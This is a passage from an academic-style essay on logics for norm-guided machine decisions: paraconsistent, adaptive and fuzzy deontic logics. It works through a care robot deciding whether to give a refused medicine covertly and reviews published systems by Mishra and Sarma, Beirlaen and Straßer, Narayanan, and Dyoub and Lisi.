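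But the signal does not show how likely a mistake is or how much harm it would do. Suppose calling the doctor does 1 point of harm by disturbing her and always prevents a mistake, while giving insulin to a patient who has in fact refused it does 20 points of harm. Calling is then worthwhile if the probability that the patient has refused is above 5%. If the medicine is a vitamin pill and the mistake does only 2 points of harm, the probability has to be above 50%. The third value is ½ for both medicines at any probability between those two thresholds, so a robot that relies on it will call too often about vitamins or not often enough about insulin.

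It may also call so often that a doctor would soon stop reading the calls carefully. Suppose a norm has ten conditions joined by "and", and each is independently unsettled 5% of the time and otherwise true. The conjunction has the value ½ whenever at least one condition does, which happens in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of cases.

Asking for help can also break a norm, as calling the doctor breaks N3. A designer who makes the call automatic has already decided, for every patient and every medicine, that N3 matters less than the risk of a wrong dose.

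A machine needs a fallback rule for when nobody is available to ask. A car with an emergency vehicle behind it cannot wait for advice, and the doctor may not answer the care robot. While the robot waits for a reply, it is in effect accepting the refusal. One simple rule is to prefer the action that people can most easily undo. This favours withholding a vitamin pill, which the patient can take in the morning, over giving a covert dose, which nobody can take back. The rule works less well for insulin, where a delay can do permanent harm.

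Otherwise the fallback has to come from numerical methods. The robot accepts the refusal when the doctor is out of reach, whether it maximises expected choiceworthiness or minimises weighted violations as in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*. A designer who has written down the scores or weights may as well use them when the doctor is available too, since they can help the robot judge whether a call is worth making.

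## Paraconsistent logics and reasoning from contradictions

In classical logic, anyone who accepts a contradiction can prove anything in four lines. Suppose a nurse tells the care robot that the patient has refused her medicine, the patient's daughter says her mother has not, and the robot believes both. Let *A* stand for "the patient has refused" and *B* for "the front door is open".

| Line | Statement | Reason |
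|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A* | The nurse's report |
| 2 | ¬*A* | The daughter's report |
| 3 | *A* ∨ *B* | Line 1, since "*A* or *B*" is true if *A* is |
| 4 | *B* | Lines 2 and 3: one of the two is true, and it isn't *A* |

*B* could be any statement, so the robot could also prove that the door is shut. People should not reason by explosion either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives Alan Weir's example of a political leader who believes that war is always wrong but has to enter one to save lives. She should not conclude that, since she is doing wrong anyway, she may as well bomb civilians.

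A paraconsistent logic has to reject one of the steps in the proof. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in the LessWrong post *Paraconsistency and relevance*, considers denying that "*A* or *B*" follows from *A*, or denying that a proof may build on its own earlier results, though it is hard to see the point of proofs that can't. Most paraconsistent logics accept both of these principles and reject the last step, disjunctive syllogism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the proof in the twelfth century, and a school of logicians in Cologne was rejecting its last step by the late fifteenth century.

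### Priest's logic of paradox

Graham Priest's LP, short for "logic of paradox", has three truth values: true, false and both. It uses the strong Kleene tables, with ½ read as "both". The designated values are true and both, so a statement is good enough to assert if it is true, even if it is also false. An inference is valid if it never leads from designated premises to an undesignated conclusion.

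Disjunctive syllogism fails this test when *A* is both and *B* is false:

| Statement | Value | Designated? |
|---|---|---|
| *A* ∨ *B* (premise) | both | Yes |
| ¬*A* (premise) | both | Yes |
| *B* (conclusion) | false | No |

"*A* or *B*" holds here only because of *A*. Denying *A* would normally leave *B* as the only possibility, but here *A* is true as well as false, so "*A* or *B*" still holds because of *A* and nothing follows about *B*. If no statement has the value *both*, LP's tables are the classical ones and disjunctive syllogism never fails.

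Priest believes that some contradictions are true, a view called dialetheism, but you can use LP without sharing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a computer may contain contradictions because clerks made mistakes or because the data came from several sources. No general algorithm can find every contradiction, so even a designer who removes all the ones that turn up has a reason to want a logic in which the remaining ones do not entail every statement.

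### Arjuna's dilemma

Mishra and Sarma (2022), in *Tolerating Inconsistencies*, apply LP to obligations. Their main example comes from the Indian epic *Mahabharata*. The warrior Arjuna has a duty to win back his family's kingdom by force, but the opposing army includes his teachers, relatives and friends, whom he has a duty not to kill. If *K* stands for "Arjuna kills the enemy", his duties are O*K* and O¬*K*. In standard deontic logic, these two duties would imply that everything is obligatory for him.

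Mishra and Sarma take their logic from *A survey of paraconsistent logics* (2011). It keeps the ideal worlds of standard deontic logic but lets statements in those worlds have any of LP's three values (true, false or *both*). O*K* is true if *K* is true in every ideal world, false if *K* is false in at least one, and *both* otherwise. Mishra and Sarma give *K* the value *both* in every ideal world, so O*K* and O¬*K* also have that value and Arjuna can assert the two duties together. An unrelated obligation is still false if the act does not happen in at least one ideal world, so the conflict does not make every act obligatory.

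This works, but it makes the ideal worlds very strange, because in every one of them Arjuna both kills his teachers and does not kill them. *K* must be both true and false in each ideal world, since O*K* is assertible only if *K* is never simply false in an ideal world, and O¬*K* only if *K* is never simply true. An agent can normally imitate conduct in an ideal world, but nobody could both kill and not kill the same people.

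A second oddity is that, in this logic, Arjuna has a duty to kill and also has no such duty, because O*K* has the value *both* and therefore so does its negation. The story, however, contains only the two conflicting duties.

### Clashing duties and contradictory claims

Suppose the care company's handbook contains an instruction to give the dose on one page and an instruction not to give it on another. These are clashing duties, O*g* and O¬*g*. If the handbook instead contains the claims that the dose is obligatory and that it is not obligatory, the pair is O*g* and ¬O*g*. Only this second pair is a contradiction, because ¬O*g* is the negation of O*g*, while O¬*g* is a duty not to give the dose. If the nurse orders the robot to give the dose and the daughter orders it not to, the robot cannot obey both, but having both orders is not a contradiction.

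Standard deontic logic hides the difference between clashing duties and contradictory claims about a duty, because its axiom D turns every clash into a contradiction. Without that axiom, a clash explodes only if separate duties combine into a joint duty and duties extend to their consequences. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) point out in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* that restricting either principle also stops the explosion, so paraconsistency is only one repair among several. Contradictory claims about a duty, O*g* and ¬O*g*, entail everything by the four-line proof without any principle about duties, so the only ways to avoid explosion are to use a paraconsistent logic or withdraw one of the claims.

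The other repairs also have drawbacks. Strasser and colleagues object that Lou Goble's repair, which relies on permissions to restrict closure, requires the designer to add those permissions by hand. In a long rulebook, the designer may not notice that some combination of norms forbids an act. Adding a permission for that act then creates an outright contradiction, and the logic still explodes.

Beirlaen and Straßer (2012), in *Two Adaptive Logics of Norm-Propositions*, treat the two kinds of conflict differently within one logic. "The dose is obligatory" can be an order or a report that some body of norms requires the dose. The report cannot be both true and false, because the body of norms either contains such a norm or does not. Beirlaen and Straßer therefore use classical negation outside the obligation operator O and a paraconsistent negation inside it. The logic allows O*g* together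 with O¬*g*, but treats O*g* together with ¬O*g* as a mistake. This seems right for a robot that looks up its norms in a file, since it can check what the file contains.

Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli, who published the first paraconsistent deontic logic in 1986, expected real moral codes to contain logical contradictions as well as clashing duties, because moral concepts are imprecise. Their system has a weak negation, which tolerates contradictions, and a strong one, which behaves classically. In *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFI's*, Vaz and Coniglio (2025) show that the system can accommodate a duty to do something and a duty not to do it if the negation is weak, but explodes if it is strong. They suggest that the weak form suits minor dilemmas, such as whether to skip a class for what may be a favourite band's last concert, and that Sophie's choice needs the strong form. Logics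 higher in the same family can also tolerate conflicts in the strong form.

Vaz and Coniglio leave open whether the distinction matters in real dilemmas, but it probably does not. The appropriate negation does not depend on how much is at stake. The student cannot both attend the class and miss it, just as Sophie cannot both save a child and let that child die. For physical acts like these, "not" is most naturally read classically. Every logic in the family can define a fully classical negation, and duties that conflict under that negation still lead to explosion.

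Preferences can conflict in the same two ways. A patient may prefer having a medicine because it works and also prefer not having it because it makes her sick. These two preferences do not contradict each other. But they lead to a contradiction if we add the natural-sounding rule that anyone who prefers not having something does not prefer having it. Her second preference then implies that she does not prefer having the medicine, which contradicts the first. Since she prefers having the medicine, either she prefers having it or she prefers a flooded bathroom. But she also does not prefer having the medicine, so by disjunctive syllogism she prefers a flooded bathroom.

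One solution is to treat disjunctive syllogism as a rule that works for most people's preferences but fails when someone's preferences conflict. It seems simpler to drop the added rule, which, like axiom D, assumes that wants never conflict. A more conservative reply is that the patient's preferences are consistent once you specify the time or circumstances of each. That is plausible if she wants the medicine at breakfast and not at supper, but less so if she feels both wants at once.

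### A logic for several agents

Clashing duties often belong to different people. *Nonmonotonic reasoning with normative conflicts in multi-agent deontic logic* (Beirlaen and Straßer, 2012) adds an operator for "this person or group brings it about that". The operator makes it possible to state that the nurse ought to make sure the patient gets the dose and the robot ought to make sure the patient does not. Each has a consistent set of duties, but they cannot both succeed. The operator also distinguishes joint duties from individual ones. If the nurse and the robot ought to lift the patient together, it doesn't follow that either ought to lift the patient alone.

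They first build this logic on a classical foundation, where any such conflict causes an explosion, and then replace the foundation with LP. The resulting logic tolerates conflicts between agents, conflicts within one agent, and conflicts between a duty and a permission. For instance, the law may permit a Muslim in Western Europe to drink alcohol while their religion forbids it. The logic also tolerates contradictory claims about a duty, and an earlier version, *A paraconsistent multi-agent framework for dealing with normative conflicts*, lists "contradictory norms" among the conflicts it covers.

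As in Mishra and Sarma's logic, a clash of duties leads to a contradiction. If the robot ought to give the dose, then it may give it, but if it also ought not to give it, then it is not the case that it may. Beirlaen and Straßer note that Priest himself would object, since he accepts that norms can conflict but denies that this makes any contradiction true. For readers who agree with Priest, they offer a variant that drops two rules: that a duty not to act implies that acting is not permitted, and that permission not to act implies that acting is not a duty. In that variant, the robot can have clashing duties without contradictory claims about them.

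The more serious cost is the loss of disjunctive syllogism. Suppose the robot has these two instructions:

- Call the nurse or the doctor.
- Do not call the nurse.

The natural conclusion is that the robot ought to call the doctor, but the logic does not allow it, because "the robot calls the nurse" might have the value *both* in an ideal world where the robot does not call the doctor. Deontic logicians call this pattern the Smith argument. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) points out that paraconsistent deontic logics cannot easily account for it, since they usually block disjunctive syllogism. Like Chellas's logic, they stop conflicts from spreading by giving up an inference that people use every day, even when there is no conflict.

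Modus ponens, which lets you infer "*B*" from "*A*" and "if *A* then *B*", also fails when "if *A* then *B*" is short for "not *A*, or *B*". Mishra and Sarma avoid this by adding a separate conditional that obeys the rule. Beirlaen and Straßer see some advantage in not adding one. For example, given the norm "if the robot gives the dose, it records the dose", modus ponens would turn the disputed duty to give the dose into a duty to record it, with no sign that the new duty rests on one side of an unresolved conflict.

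Vaz Silva and Skurt (2026), in *Modal Extensions for CLoN with Bi-neighborhood Semantics*, build on a logic with an even weaker negation, which obeys so few laws that they call it "half a negation". They aim to provide a minimal base to which logicians can add deontic principles one at a time while still allowing for dilemmas. A robot using this base logic could not infer "do not call the nurse" from "call neither the nurse nor the doctor", so a designer would need to add a good deal before the robot could follow ordinary instructions.

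### Conclusions that the robot may have to withdraw

Disjunctive syllogism fails only when there is a contradiction about the statement it eliminates. Adaptive logics, developed by Diderik Batens and other logicians in Ghent, therefore allow it until such a contradiction turns up.

From the robot's two instructions, Beirlaen and Straßer's paraconsistent logic cannot prove that the robot ought to call the doctor. It can prove something weaker: either the robot ought to call the doctor, or some ideal world contains a contradiction about calling the nurse. Their adaptive logic assumes that there is no such contradiction, draws the conclusion, and records the assumption next to it. With *n* for "the robot calls the nurse", *d* for "the robot calls the doctor" and P for "it is permitted that", a proof could run as follows:

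| Line | Statement | Reason | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(*n* ∨ *d*) | First instruction | None |
| 2 | O¬*n* | Second instruction | None |
| 3 | O*d* | Lines 1 and 2 | P(*n* ∧ ¬*n*) is false |
| 4 | P*n* | Permission found later in the care plan | None |
| 5 | P(*n* ∧ ¬*n*) | Lines 2 and 4 | None |

At line 3, the robot concludes that it ought to call the doctor. It then finds a permission to call the nurse, which conflicts with its second instruction. Line 5 contradicts the assumption behind line 3, so the logic marks line 3 as withdrawn. In classical logic, a new premise can never remove a conclusion. In this logic, a conclusion can disappear even without a new premise, because more reasoning may reveal a contradiction hidden in the original instructions. The conclusion can also return if further reasoning clears the assumption, but these revisions don't help if the robot has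 already acted.

In this case, the withdrawal also seems too cautious. Calling the doctor obeys both instructions and is compatible with the permission, which the robot need not use. Calling the nurse breaks the second instruction, and calling nobody breaks the first. Calling the doctor is therefore the only option that breaks no norm, yet the logic withdraws the duty to do it. A solver that minimises violations would have found this option.

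Adaptive logics differ in how far they spread suspicion when it is unclear where a contradiction lies. Suppose the robot has four instructions, which follow the pattern of one of Beirlaen and Straßer's examples:

- Call the nurse or the doctor.
- Call the daughter or the doctor.
- Call neither the nurse nor the daughter.
- You may call the nurse or the daughter.

The last two conflict, but they don't show whether the problem concerns the nurse or the daughter. Under the *reliability* strategy, the robot relies on nothing to do with either of them, so it has no duty to call the doctor. Under a bolder strategy, *minimal abnormality*, it assumes no more contradictions than necessary. If the problem concerns the nurse, the second and third instructions still imply that the robot should call the doctor; if it concerns the daughter, the first and third do. The robot ought to call the doctor either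 way. The bolder strategy gives the better answer here, though Strasser and colleagues warn that it takes more computation.

If the premises contain no conflict, both strategies yield every conclusion of the classical version of the logic. Strasser and colleagues think any conflict-tolerant deontic logic should meet a standard of this kind. They use the same technique to repair Goble's logic. The repaired logic assumes that an obligatory act is permitted unless the norms show otherwise, so the designer no longer has to add permissions by hand. The repair also shows that adaptive reasoning does not depend on paraconsistency.

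A cautious designer might want the robot to act only on conclusions that no further reasoning could overturn. A program can find these conclusions for a finite list of simple norms, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a conclusion is one of them.

### Tolerating a conflict and resolving it

Suppose the doctor is out of reach, so that N1 requires the dose and N2 forbids it. An adaptive logic contains this conflict well. If the robot must either tell the daughter about the refusal or write it in the log, and N3 forbids telling anyone, it can still conclude that it ought to write in the log, because no contradiction has come up about telling the daughter. If it must either give the dose or throw it away, N2 would normally imply that it ought to throw the dose away, but the logic withdraws that conclusion because N1 requires giving the dose. This is sensible, since the robot should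 not destroy the medicine on the basis of only one side of an unsettled conflict.

But the covert dose remains both required and forbidden. In the main version of Beirlaen and Straßer's logic, it is also both permitted and not permitted. A planner that keeps every option it can prove permitted would keep the covert dose, while one that removes every option it can prove not permitted would remove it. These two tests are equivalent in standard deontic logic, but here the programmer's choice between them would decide whether the patient gets the medicine.

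In Arjuna's story too, the logic can tolerate the conflict without resolving it. The god Krishna tells him that duties for extraordinary situations take priority over duties for ordinary ones, and that in a war he must fight. Mishra and Sarma recognise that their logic does not supply this priority. They refer to the ranking of normative sources that Glavaničová and Pascucci propose, and they hope to develop a version of the logic that takes account of context. Even if the robot accepted Krishna's answer, it might still not know whether a refused dose is an extraordinary situation.

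Another approach is to measure how much the norms conflict. Arieli, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) do this for constrained input/output logic in *Deontic Reasoning Based On Inconsistency Measures*. The measure they examine most closely is the smallest number of norms you would have to drop to make the rest consistent. In their approach, a conclusion can follow if insisting on its opposite would increase the conflict.

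For N1 and N2, the measure is 1 and stays at 1 whether you insist on giving the dose or on withholding it, so the robot gets no recommendation. Adding an instruction from the family to give the dose makes the case match one of their examples. Insisting on giving the dose then means dropping one norm, and insisting on withholding it means dropping two, so the robot ought to give the dose covertly. Kulicki and Trypuz's four deontic values did not depend on how many norms were on each side, whereas here the count determines the recommendation. The family's instruction would change the recommendation even if it only repeated N1 in other words. Counting each norm once in effect gives every norm the same weight, which needs as much justification as any other choice of weights.

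### Whether moral uncertainty involves contradiction

A paraconsistent logic is useful to an agent that accepts statements that contradict each other. Someone torn between two moral theories need not accept contradictory statements. With credence 0.45 in the welfare theory and 0.55 in the autonomy theory, the robot regards it as possible that covert dosing is right and possible that it is wrong, but it does not accept both claims. Its credences add up to 1, as ordinary probabilities do.

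A commenter on Armstrong's post, endoself, objected to paraconsistent logics in general. Endoself wrote that a system that believes both *A* and not-*A* "has already made a mistake", and that probability theory, not non-classical logic, solved the problem of ordinary uncertainty. Armstrong replied that the post was presenting these logics, not advocating them.

Armstrong became interested in paraconsistent logics through a different problem, that of how an AI agent reasons about actions it will not take. Suppose an agent will receive 5 if it outputs 1 and 10 if it outputs anything else. It somehow comes to accept the statement "if I output 1, I get 5, and if I don't, I lose 200". It therefore outputs 1 and gets 5 instead of 10. Its choice makes the statement true in classical logic, where any "if" sentence with a false condition is true. Armstrong hoped that relevance logics, a family of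 paraconsistent logics that require a real connection between the two halves of an "if" sentence, could prevent this.

Another commenter, DanielLC, suggested using conditional probabilities instead. Armstrong agreed that this was the most promising approach, but said relevance logics deserved "at least a glance". A third commenter, twanvl, pointed out that a conditional probability is undefined if the condition has probability 0. An agent certain that it will output 1 would then have no probabilities for what happens if it outputs anything else, unless it never lets a probability reach 0.

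endoself's objection seems right for moral uncertainty, but it leaves open that a system might usefully represent contradictions among things that are not beliefs, such as a robot's stored instructions. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski designed one of the first paraconsistent logics, in 1948, for a similar purpose. He imagined a discussion among people who disagree with each other but are each consistent. His logic does not combine one speaker's claims with another's, so the disagreement never becomes a single contradictory statement. You could treat moral theories as the speakers and record that covert dosing is right according to one theory and wrong according to another. Both records are true and they do not conflict, but they give the robot no way to choose.

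Moral doubt can produce an inconsistent set of beliefs, much as in the paradox of the preface, where an author believes every claim in a book but also believes that the book must contain an error. Suppose a robot's designers give it a hundred moral principles and are 99% confident of each. If the principles are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the designers should expect at least one to be wrong. A robot that stores beliefs simply as accepted statements would accept each principle and also accept that at least one of them is false. Classical logic would let it derive anything from those beliefs, so it would need a paraconsistent logic or some other restriction. A robot that stores credences can consistently assign 0.99 to each principle and about 0.63 to the claim that at least one is false.

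## Fuzzy logic and degrees of truth for norms

Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth, which measure how far a vague statement holds even when all the facts are known. Like credences, they are numbers between 0 and 1 that a designer can give a robot. If a patient understands most, but not all, of what the doctor told her about a medicine, "her refusal is competent" might hold to degree 0.6. Lotfi Zadeh introduced the theory of fuzzy sets behind this logic in 1965, and engineers use fuzzy logic in control systems.

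### From measurements to degrees

A membership function converts a measurement into a degree of truth. Suppose the care company tests how well patients understand their treatment and marks the test out of 30. The designer decides that "competent" is true to degree 0 for scores up to 10 and to degree 1 for scores of 20 or more, with the degree rising linearly in between. A score of 16 gives (16 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.6. Suppose also that a nurse rates the harm of missing a dose from 0 to 10, and that the degree of "serious" rises linearly from 0 at a rating of 3 to 1 at a rating of 8. A rating of 6.5 gives 0.7.

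Words for the middle of a scale need a curve that rises and then falls. A common choice is a trapezoid with corners at *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

μ(*x*) = max(min((*x* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*), 1, (*d* − *x*)/(*d* − *c*)), 0)

Here μ(*x*) is the degree for the measurement *x*. If "moderate" has corners at 1, 3, 5 and 8, a harm rated 6.5 is moderate to degree 0.5 and serious to degree 0.7. These degrees add up to more than 1, which the probabilities of two exclusive alternatives cannot do.

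### Three ways to compute "and"

Fuzzy logicians usually compute "not" as 1 − *x*, but they have several rules for "and". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes three main ones:

| Rule | Formula | 0.6 and 0.7 | Ten conditions, each 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(*x*, *y*) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Product | *x* × *y* | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(*x* + *y* − 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0 |

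The Łukasiewicz rule is easier to understand in terms of falsity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on many-valued logic explains that the rule adds up how false the parts are. If one statement is 0.4 false and another is 0.3 false, their conjunction is 0.7 false, and so 0.3 true.

All three rules are t-norms, which means the order and grouping of the parts don't matter, raising the degree of one part never lowers the result, and adding a fully true part changes nothing. Every other continuous t-norm is built piecewise from these three.

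The choice matters most in long chains of reasoning. In the blood-drop series, taking one more drop never seems to turn a harmless act into a wrong one. If a body contains about 100,000 drops, the argument for taking them all needs about 100,000 steps of the form "if taking this many drops is all right, so is taking one more". Suppose each step holds to degree 0.99999. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, the small amounts of falsity add up, so the argument gives no support to taking all the blood. Under the minimum rule, they don't add up, and the argument would establish to degree 0.99999 that taking all of it is fine. A designer who uses the minimum therefore has to assign at least one step a lower degree of truth. Even so, the minimum is the usual choice in the machine ethics systems described below.

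### A fuzzy controller at the bedside

Suppose the doctor is out of reach and the designer has rewritten N2 and N1 as fuzzy rules:

- If the refusal is competent, do not give the dose covertly.
- If the harm is serious, give the dose covertly.

A fuzzy controller reaches a decision in four steps:

1. It *fuzzifies* the measurements. The test score of 16 becomes "competent to degree 0.6", and the harm rating of 6.5 becomes "serious to degree 0.7".
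2. It *fires* the rules. Each rule applies to the degree that its condition holds, so the first has strength 0.6 and the second 0.7.
3. It *combines* the results. If withholding the dose has the value 0 and giving it has the value 1, each rule pulls the output towards its own value in proportion to its strength.
4. It *defuzzifies*, which means converting the combined result into a single number. A common method takes the centre of gravity, here a weighted average: (0.6 × 0 + 0.7 × 1) / (0.6 + 0.7) = 0.54.

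With a threshold of 0.5, the robot slips the medicine into the patient's tea. But small changes to either membership curve reverse the decision:

| Design | Competent | Serious | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curves | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 | Give |
| Harm fully serious at 9 instead of 8 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | Withhold |
| Refusal fully competent at 18 instead of 20 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.48 | Withhold |

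The patient, her test score and the nurse's rating are the same in every row.

Any method that ends in a choice will be sensitive near its threshold, and a defender could say that the two options are about equally good there. That is reassuring for a heater, which can run at 54% of its power, but the robot can't give 54% of a covert dose, so a tiny change in the output makes a large difference to the patient. A designer could reduce the risk by having the robot act only on outputs well away from 0.5 and otherwise keep trying to reach the doctor. It is also hard to know which curve to correct, because evidence can show that a credence was too high, but no fact about the patient determines whether harm becomes fully serious at 8 or at 9. The designer could survey nurses about how they use the word "serious", though they may disagree by more than one point.

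The arithmetic also gives 0.7 of seriousness more weight than 0.6 of competence, which is a moral judgement that neither curve was designed to express. If the designer multiplies the rules' strengths by the weights that N1 and N2 had earlier, 3 and 5, the output falls to 0.41 and the robot withholds the dose. The robot also withholds the dose if the rules are unweighted but the second applies only when the harm is serious *and* the refusal is not competent. The second rule's strength is then min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4, and the output is 0.40.

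The centre of gravity also does not show how severe a conflict is. The output is 0.5 whether both rules apply to degree 1 or both apply to degree 0.1, although the first case is a serious dilemma and in the second neither norm is very relevant. Belnap's separate values for *both* and *neither* kept a similar distinction, which the designer loses here unless the robot also records how strongly each rule applies.

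### Why a degree of truth is not a credence

Suppose the robot was out of the room and has credence 0.5 that the patient refused and 0.5 that she did not. Its credence that she both refused and did not refuse must be 0. If you treat the credences as degrees of truth, the minimum rule gives this conjunction a value of 0.5.

A different rule for "and" would not solve the problem. The Łukasiewicz rule gives 0 here, but it also gives 0 if you join "she refused" to itself, when the robot's credence should be 0.5. Both inputs are 0.5 in each case, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can give 0 for one and 0.5 for the other. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, make the same point with a weather example, in which the probability of sunshine at noon and rain at midnight depends on how the two are related as well as on the probability of each.

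*Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* attributes a long-running controversy in AI research to the confusion between belief and truth. It shows that a system that always computes the belief in a compound statement from the beliefs in its parts can at best express very little and at worst collapses into plain true and false. For example, suppose the system uses the minimum rule for "and". If a belief has strength *x*, its negation has strength 1 − *x*, and every contradiction has strength 0, then min(*x*, 1 − *x*) = 0, so *x* must be 0 or 1.

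The two kinds of number are easier to compare if you think of degrees of truth as votes. Suppose six nurses out of ten call the refusal competent and seven call the harm serious. The share who accept both statements is at least 0.3, when the two groups overlap as little as possible (the Łukasiewicz rule), and at most 0.6, when one group contains the other (the minimum rule). If the opinions are independent, it is 0.42 (the product rule). Each rule therefore corresponds to a different assumption about how the votes overlap. The minimum rule suits nurses who differ only in how sceptical they are.

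Nurses who reason classically will not accept both a statement and its negation, however sceptical they are. Lawry found that you can fully recover the minimum rule for "and" and the maximum rule for "or" from probabilities over assignments of Kleene's three values, but for only some statements from probabilities over classical assignments. The fuzzy rules are therefore reasonable because of borderline cases, and a robot that doesn't know what happened only because it was out of the room is not facing a borderline case.

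Treating credences as degrees of truth has worse effects when the doubt is about moral theories. Suppose the care robot has credence 0.45 in the welfare theory and 0.55 in the autonomy theory. If these were degrees of truth, "the dose is right and wrong" would be true to degree 0.45, although the robot is certain that the theories cannot both be correct. With the maximum used for "or", "one of the two theories is correct" would be true only to degree 0.55, although the robot's credence in it is 1. Fuzzy logic therefore misrepresents doubt between rival theories, though it suits vague terms such as "serious harm".

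A designer can still use credences inside a fuzzy system. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, point out that "probable" is a vague word. They set the degree of truth of "it is probable that she refused" to the probability that she refused. "It is probable that she refused, and it is probable that she did not" can then be true to degree 0.5, while "it is probable that she refused and did not" has degree 0. They also give axioms for such statements and prove that an assignment of degrees satisfies them exactly when it comes from a probability function. So the robot could have a fuzzy rule about a probable refusal, as long as it works out the probabilities of compound statements before applying the fuzzy rules.

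### Whether rightness comes in degrees

The best reply is that moral terms may hold by degrees. Some harms are more serious than others, some refusals are more competent, and in the series of drops, permissibility seems to fade gradually. Nicholas Smith argues that vagueness consists in a closeness principle: statements of the same form about two indistinguishable things should be close in truth. A robot that followed this principle would not treat someone who scores 15 on a test as incompetent and someone who scores 16 as competent. Cintula and colleagues note that Łukasiewicz logic fits the principle, but that logics in which only the order of the degrees matters, such as the one the minimum rule generates, arguably don't.

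If rightness also comes in degrees, then "the covert dose is right and wrong" may fairly describe an act that protects a patient by deceiving her. The contradiction, which was absurd when the degrees were read as credences, would then be a sensible way to report the act's mixed moral qualities.

This reply is convincing for the words inside norms, and it may be correct for rightness too. But it doesn't turn the robot's credences into degrees of truth. Supporters of the welfare theory do not hold that covert dosing is 45% right, and a designer with divided credence thinks one of the theories may be mistaken. A designer who accepts degrees of rightness can also be unsure what they are. Suppose you have credence 0.5 that the dose is right to degree 0.9 and credence 0.5 that it is right to degree 0.1. The average degree is 0.5, the same as if you knew the dose was right to degree 0.5, but only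 in the first case could you learn more from a good argument. A robot that faces both uncertainty and partial rightness needs both credences and degrees of truth, and therefore a theory of probability for statements that can be partly true.

### Taking control of a car

Researchers have designed several fuzzy systems for ethical decisions. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle* (Narayanan, 2019) describes an early one for deciding when a car should take control from its human driver. Sensors report the distance to the next vehicle, the position in the lane and the speed, and each reading is low risk to some degree and high risk to some degree. For instance, 40 mph is fully low risk, 80 mph is fully high risk, and 60 mph is low risk and high risk to degree 0.5 each.

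Under one pair of rules, taking control is "right" if all three risks are high and "wrong" if all three are low. A second pair does the same for "good" and "bad", which Narayanan intended to reflect the effects on the driver's autonomy. The controller computes "and" as the minimum of the conditions' degrees of truth, and a final stage merges the two results into a score from 1 to 10.

Narayanan simulated changing sensor readings and sorted 308 samples by their scores. In 227 there was no ethical reason to take control, in 61 the car should take control, and 20 were in a grey area. A rule-learning program reproduced all 308 labels and also correctly labelled every sample held back for testing. But the labels came from the controller's own scores, so the perfect accuracy shows only that simple rules can summarise the controller. Narayanan did not compare the results with human judgements and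 chose the parameters "for demonstration purposes".

The grey area may not represent a moral balance either. In the learned rule for it, both pairs of rules give exactly 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, which is probably what the software returned when no rule applied. If a car drives slowly but much too close to the one in front, the risks are neither all high nor all low, so taking the minimum gives every rule a strength of 0.

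Narayanan also tested a dilemma in which the car must hit a child in the road or swerve into an adult on the pavement. Narayanan used the median score of the 26 samples to separate "swerve" from "go straight ahead", so about half of the samples fall on each side, whatever the moral merits of swerving.

### Checking a model of a refused medicine

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) models a case close to the one in this comparison. A competent adult refuses a medicine, and a care robot must choose whether to accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. The model computes a risk of physical harm from two ratings out of 10, one for the severity of the patient's illness and one for her mental condition. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium and tries again immediately if it is high.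 The model multiplies each rule's result by a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the experts believe the rule.

Dyoub and Lisi translated the rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram in which statements and rules are linked nodes and degrees of truth pass from one to the next. A designer can trace every path through the net to look for missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules. They reported no missing, circular or redundant ones. This check is useful for a large rulebook, but rules that pass it can still produce terrible advice.

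They therefore also compared the model with a reference that they had built with domain experts. The comparison showed that the model ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine and lacked a rule about them, so they added both. They then tested two inferences for which an expert had supplied a minimum result:

- If the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, "the risk is high" should exceed 0.7. The model gave min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72 and passed.
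- If the illness is of medium severity to degree 0.9, the mental condition is good to degree 0.8 and the long-term consequences are medium to degree 0.8, "try again later" should exceed 0.7. The model gave 0.64 and failed.

The second calculation seems to leave out a step, because it uses two rules in a row, each with a certainty factor of 0.8, but applies only the first factor. Applying both gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which is a clearer failure. The failure may come more from the arithmetic than from the ethics, because each extra rule in a chain multiplies the result by another number below 1. An expert who considers the case as a whole has no reason to lower the answer in the same way.

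So the validation compared the model with one reference model and ran two numerical tests, of which the model being validated passed one. Dyoub and Lisi had programmed only the part that computes risk, not the part that chooses an action. They plan more complex cases and real-world experiments. The example also measures only physical harm. The dilemma arises partly from the patient's autonomy, but no input represents it, so the model cannot weigh N2 against N1.

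### Distress and the curtains

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) designed a nursing-home robot that must decide whether to open the curtains when a resident asks. If the resident is dressed, the robot opens them. If the resident is undressed, it opens them if the resident is highly distressed and keeps them closed otherwise.

Both "dressed" and "highly distressed" are vague, and the first shows why degrees differ from probabilities. A resident might decide that a dress makes her dressed to degree 1, a top to 0.4 and socks to 0.1, with a threshold of 0.8. In winter she is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but socks still make her less dressed than a sundress would. The published algorithm adds up the values of different garments and counts each distinct value only once, so extra socks do not raise the total. But if she rates a shirt and trousers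 at 0.5 each and wears both, the total is still 0.5, and the algorithm classifies her as undressed.
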